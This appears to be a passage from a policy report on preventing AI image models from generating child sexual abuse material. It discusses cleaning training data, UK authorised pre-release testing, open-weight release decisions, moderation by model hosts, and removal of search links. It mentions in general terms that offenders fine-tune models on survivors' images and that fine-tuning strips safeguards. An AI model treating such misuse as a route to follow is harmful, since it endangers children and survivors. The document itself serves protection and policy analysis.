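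Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported many hundreds of instances of known CSAM. He relied mainly on automated matching against records of known material. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers reported the links to child protection organisations and did not view the abuse images.

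LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version the following August. To clean it, LAION used about 16 million hashes from the IWF and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and others from Thiel. LAION (2024) removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported, and called the total an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. That is fair for material the organisations already knew about, but hash matching cannot find abuse images that nobody has recorded. LAION had filtered the original dataset before releasing it and concluded that filters alone were not reliable enough.

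LAION urged people who still had copies of the original to switch to the cleaned version, or to compare the two and delete whatever LAION had removed, but it could not make them. The Stanford Internet Observatory pointed out that open datasets are hard to clean or withdraw when no central authority holds the data. It also recommended that developers retire image models trained on the original and stop distributing them "where feasible". One company later removed such a model from a major hosting site, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). This ended downloads from that site, but people who already had the model could keep using it.

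Some developers now screen data before training. Google told Thorn that it had found CSAM while preparing datasets in 2025 and had reported it to the US clearing house. Meta said it filtered its data too, except for datasets that people had fully reviewed or that came from platforms with what it considered adequate safeguards. The second exception saves work but makes Meta dependent on other companies' moderation.

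Even a perfectly screened dataset would not be enough. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), which summarizes the first year's lessons, warns that models can combine separately learned lawful material into abusive images. Signatories have therefore also promised to address the risk of training on both adult sexual content and depictions of children. This may make a base model less useful to offenders. But screening cannot prevent someone from fine-tuning a model on recordings of a survivor's abuse, because the developer never had those images.

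### Testing before release

A developer can also test whether a model produces abuse images before releasing it. In the UK this has been legally risky, because the test itself could create an illegal image. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister handling the bill in the House of Lords, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

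The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers fix this by making regulations that give authorised testers a defence to specified offences. An earlier version of the bill covered only testing for CSAM, but the final version also covers other forms of child sexual abuse, such as advice on grooming, as well as extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF. The government also promised a group of experts to help design safeguards for sensitive data, prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

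The power does not authorise anyone to test models until ministers make regulations. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* specifies the draft affirmative procedure, so both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations first. In the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government said that authorisation would come with rigorous conditions. The power permits testing but does not require it, so a developer may still choose not to find out what its model can do. When the government announced the plan, the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025) reported that some campaigners wanted it to go further.

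Authorised testing could also improve the evidence on victim-specific models, for example by showing whether the files that offenders share really work. The Home Office factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, says that ministers could let relevant organisations possess CSA image-generators for purposes such as capability testing. But running a model of a survivor would make new abuse images of her. Some survivors already object to institutions using the original recordings, and they would have at least as much reason to object to new images. Testers could learn most of what they need about a base model without depicting any known victim.

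The main weakness of pre-release testing for open-weight models is that it doesn't cover later changes, and someone can fine-tune a model the day after its release. But tests can show that a model is unsafe even without fine-tuning, and the developer can then address the problem before publishing the weights.

### Deciding whether to publish the weights

A developer cannot reverse the decision to publish a model's weights, so it has full control only until then. Fortune (2023) reported that Google built an image model on a LAION dataset but decided in 2022 not to release it publicly, after an audit of the dataset found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. A developer in that position can keep the model private, offer it only as a hosted service or delay publishing the weights while outside experts test it.

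Child protection organisations have mostly asked for conditions on release rather than a ban on open weights. Thorn wants developers of open-weight models to clean their data, test for misuse and accept user reports, as they would for closed models. It also wants them to fund research into safeguards that still work after a model is changed. In March 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation called for a legal duty on companies to evaluate and safeguard models before release. In a Savanta poll of 2,204 UK adults that the charity published at the same time, 82% said the government should introduce regulation to ensure AI systems are safe by design, and 78% wanted companies to test for AI-related harms before release. The published results do not show whether people would give up open-weight models to get such rules.

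The European Union has moved part of the way towards such a duty. Thorn, which contributed to the AI Act's Code of Practice, says the code requires companies to document how they remove CSAM from training data and to treat CSAM as a systemic risk. But signing the code is voluntary, and its commitments on systemic risk apply only to the most capable general-purpose models, even though a much smaller image model can seriously harm a survivor.

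Defenders of open release argue that it lets researchers study models directly and lets small companies build on them without depending on a few large suppliers. It also lets people work on private images without sending them to a company. These benefits are real, but the same privacy also protects offenders. LAION similarly defends open datasets on the grounds that anyone can inspect them and find faults. Stanford's audit supports this, since the researchers could examine the dataset only because it was public. The argument applies less well to open weights because, as LAION itself points out, many developers publish them without disclosing the training data.

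The most careful defence of open models concerns marginal risk, the risk they add to what people could already do with closed models and older technology. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) accepted that developers can neither withdraw nor monitor open models, but argued that policymakers should judge these models by the risk they add. They found that for several kinds of misuse there was too little research to measure that risk. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's 2024 report on open weights recommended that the government monitor the risks and not restrict open weights at that stage.

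Open weights add risk compared with offering every image model only through a responsible hosted service. They let an offender fine-tune a model of a survivor, keep it and share it without any company being able to intervene. Image editing was already possible, but each picture took skill and time.

The comparison is less clear for a developer deciding today whether to release one more model. Offenders already have older models and will keep them either way. Withholding a new model that is no better for their purposes would protect survivors very little and deprive lawful users of some benefit. But the added risk could be large if the new model is more realistic, easier to use or able to produce video. IWF analysts linked open video models to the move from still images to video, which is good reason to suspect that new releases add some risk, though it doesn't prove it.

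Judging a new model only against those already available can also hide cumulative risk. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of developers could each add a little risk and together add a great deal. A duty to test before release would at least require each developer to estimate how much risk its model adds. The case for withholding weights is strongest when a model is clearly better than existing models at making realistic images of real people and fine-tuning removes its safeguards.

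### Moderating the sites that host models

A hosting site can remove a victim-specific model that someone else made. The model-hosting platform in Portnoff and Simpson's report said that since joining the commitments it had removed 258 models optimised to produce AI CSAM and blocked 380 attempts to upload one. It separately reported removing 282 models because they were capable of producing AI CSAM or other sexually exploitative images of children, and later restoring 15 of them with safeguards added. The two sets of removals may overlap, and the report does not break them down by who the models depicted.

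These figures show that abuse models had reached an ordinary commercial platform as well as the dark web, and that a host can find some of them. Once the platform verifies such a model, it adds the file's hash to a blocklist, and it runs a daily check of the models it already hosts. Thorn keeps a similar list for other companies. Like hash lists for images, these lists work only for files that someone has already identified.

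New models are harder to screen. In the year to April 2025, the platform did not test whether uploaded models could produce abuse images before making them available, and it had no process for reviewing the models it already hosted. It cited the volume of uploads, limited computing power and the lack of automated tools for assessing models. These constraints are real, but they mean that the public may have access to a harmful model before anyone has checked it. A host could hold new models back until it had assessed them, though this would delay lawful ones.

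The platform's rules at that time prohibited models for removing people's clothing in images, and sexual or suggestive content depicting real people. A rule about sexual content is hard to apply to a model that only reproduces someone's face. A host could instead refuse any model of a real person without proof of that person's consent. Moderators would then not have to work out a model's purpose or know that the person depicted was a survivor. This rule would also exclude some harmless models, such as those made for satire, but that seems acceptable, at least for models of private individuals.

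UK regulation is also tightening, though mainly for images. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, recommends hash matching for more services and makes clear that this includes pornography sites where users share content. It also recommends that certain services use technology to detect previously unidentified CSAM, and ban users who generate, share or upload child sexual exploitation and abuse content. Detecting new material is especially important for survivors who have had models made of them.

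The UK government's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) said that ministers would lay the measures in Parliament the same day and described them as laws that force sites to act. Ofcom describes them more cautiously, as recommendations in its codes of practice, and said it would begin to drive compliance once they had passed through Parliament. Its announcement does not mention model files. Matching files against a list of image hashes will not detect a model, so a host that followed the new measures on images could still be storing models of known victims. Ofcom plans to consult next spring on using proactive technology against a wider range of harms, and could address model files then.

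### Removing search links

Search engines can make models harder to find even though they don't control the sites that store them. Google told Thorn it had removed more than a million web addresses from its search results in 2024 because of CSAM. OpenAI said ChatGPT search uses the IWF's list of addresses where analysts have confirmed abuse images. Both measures depend on a page containing abuse images, so they may miss pages that only offer models.

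Thorn regards search and hosting as underused ways to limit access to abusive tools, because companies do not consistently remove links to these tools or assess models before offering them. Removing links takes a search company little effort and could deter people who are curious but not yet committed. However, it does not stop users from sharing files directly or through a peer-to-peer network, or from sending each other a page's address, as they did with the page of models that the IWF found.

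### What a ban on purpose-built models can achieve

The new UK offence and most hosting rules rest on the assumption that an offender needs a model made for the purpose, which may be becoming less true. Hanson wrote in November 2025 that AI tools were easily accessible and lowered the threshold for offending, for both existing and new offenders. The IWF's analysts reported in 2026 that offenders welcomed each advance in realism and in manipulating images of real children they knew. Some offenders also predicted that AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision, would soon make technical skill unnecessary. The prediction is not an IWF finding, and the offenders have an interest in its coming true, but general-purpose tools have been getting easier to use.

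If an ordinary application could produce a convincing likeness of a survivor without special preparation, there might be no victim-specific model for police to find or for a host to remove. Making the image would still be a crime, but the ban on purpose-built models would probably not cover the application.

The ban would still be useful. Models of known victims already exist, and some offenders sell them for what the Home Office calls "significant profits". Police could act against a seller without first finding an image, and a host would have a clear legal reason to remove the file. Removing a freely downloadable model of a survivor like Olivia could reduce the number of people making new images of her, even if it does not stop the most determined offenders.

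The ban cannot make general-purpose tools safe. If offenders no longer need to fine-tune those tools, much more will depend on whether developers prevent them from producing sexual images of children. A company that hosts its tool can keep improving its safeguards after release, but a company that publishes weights has to make them effective beforehand.
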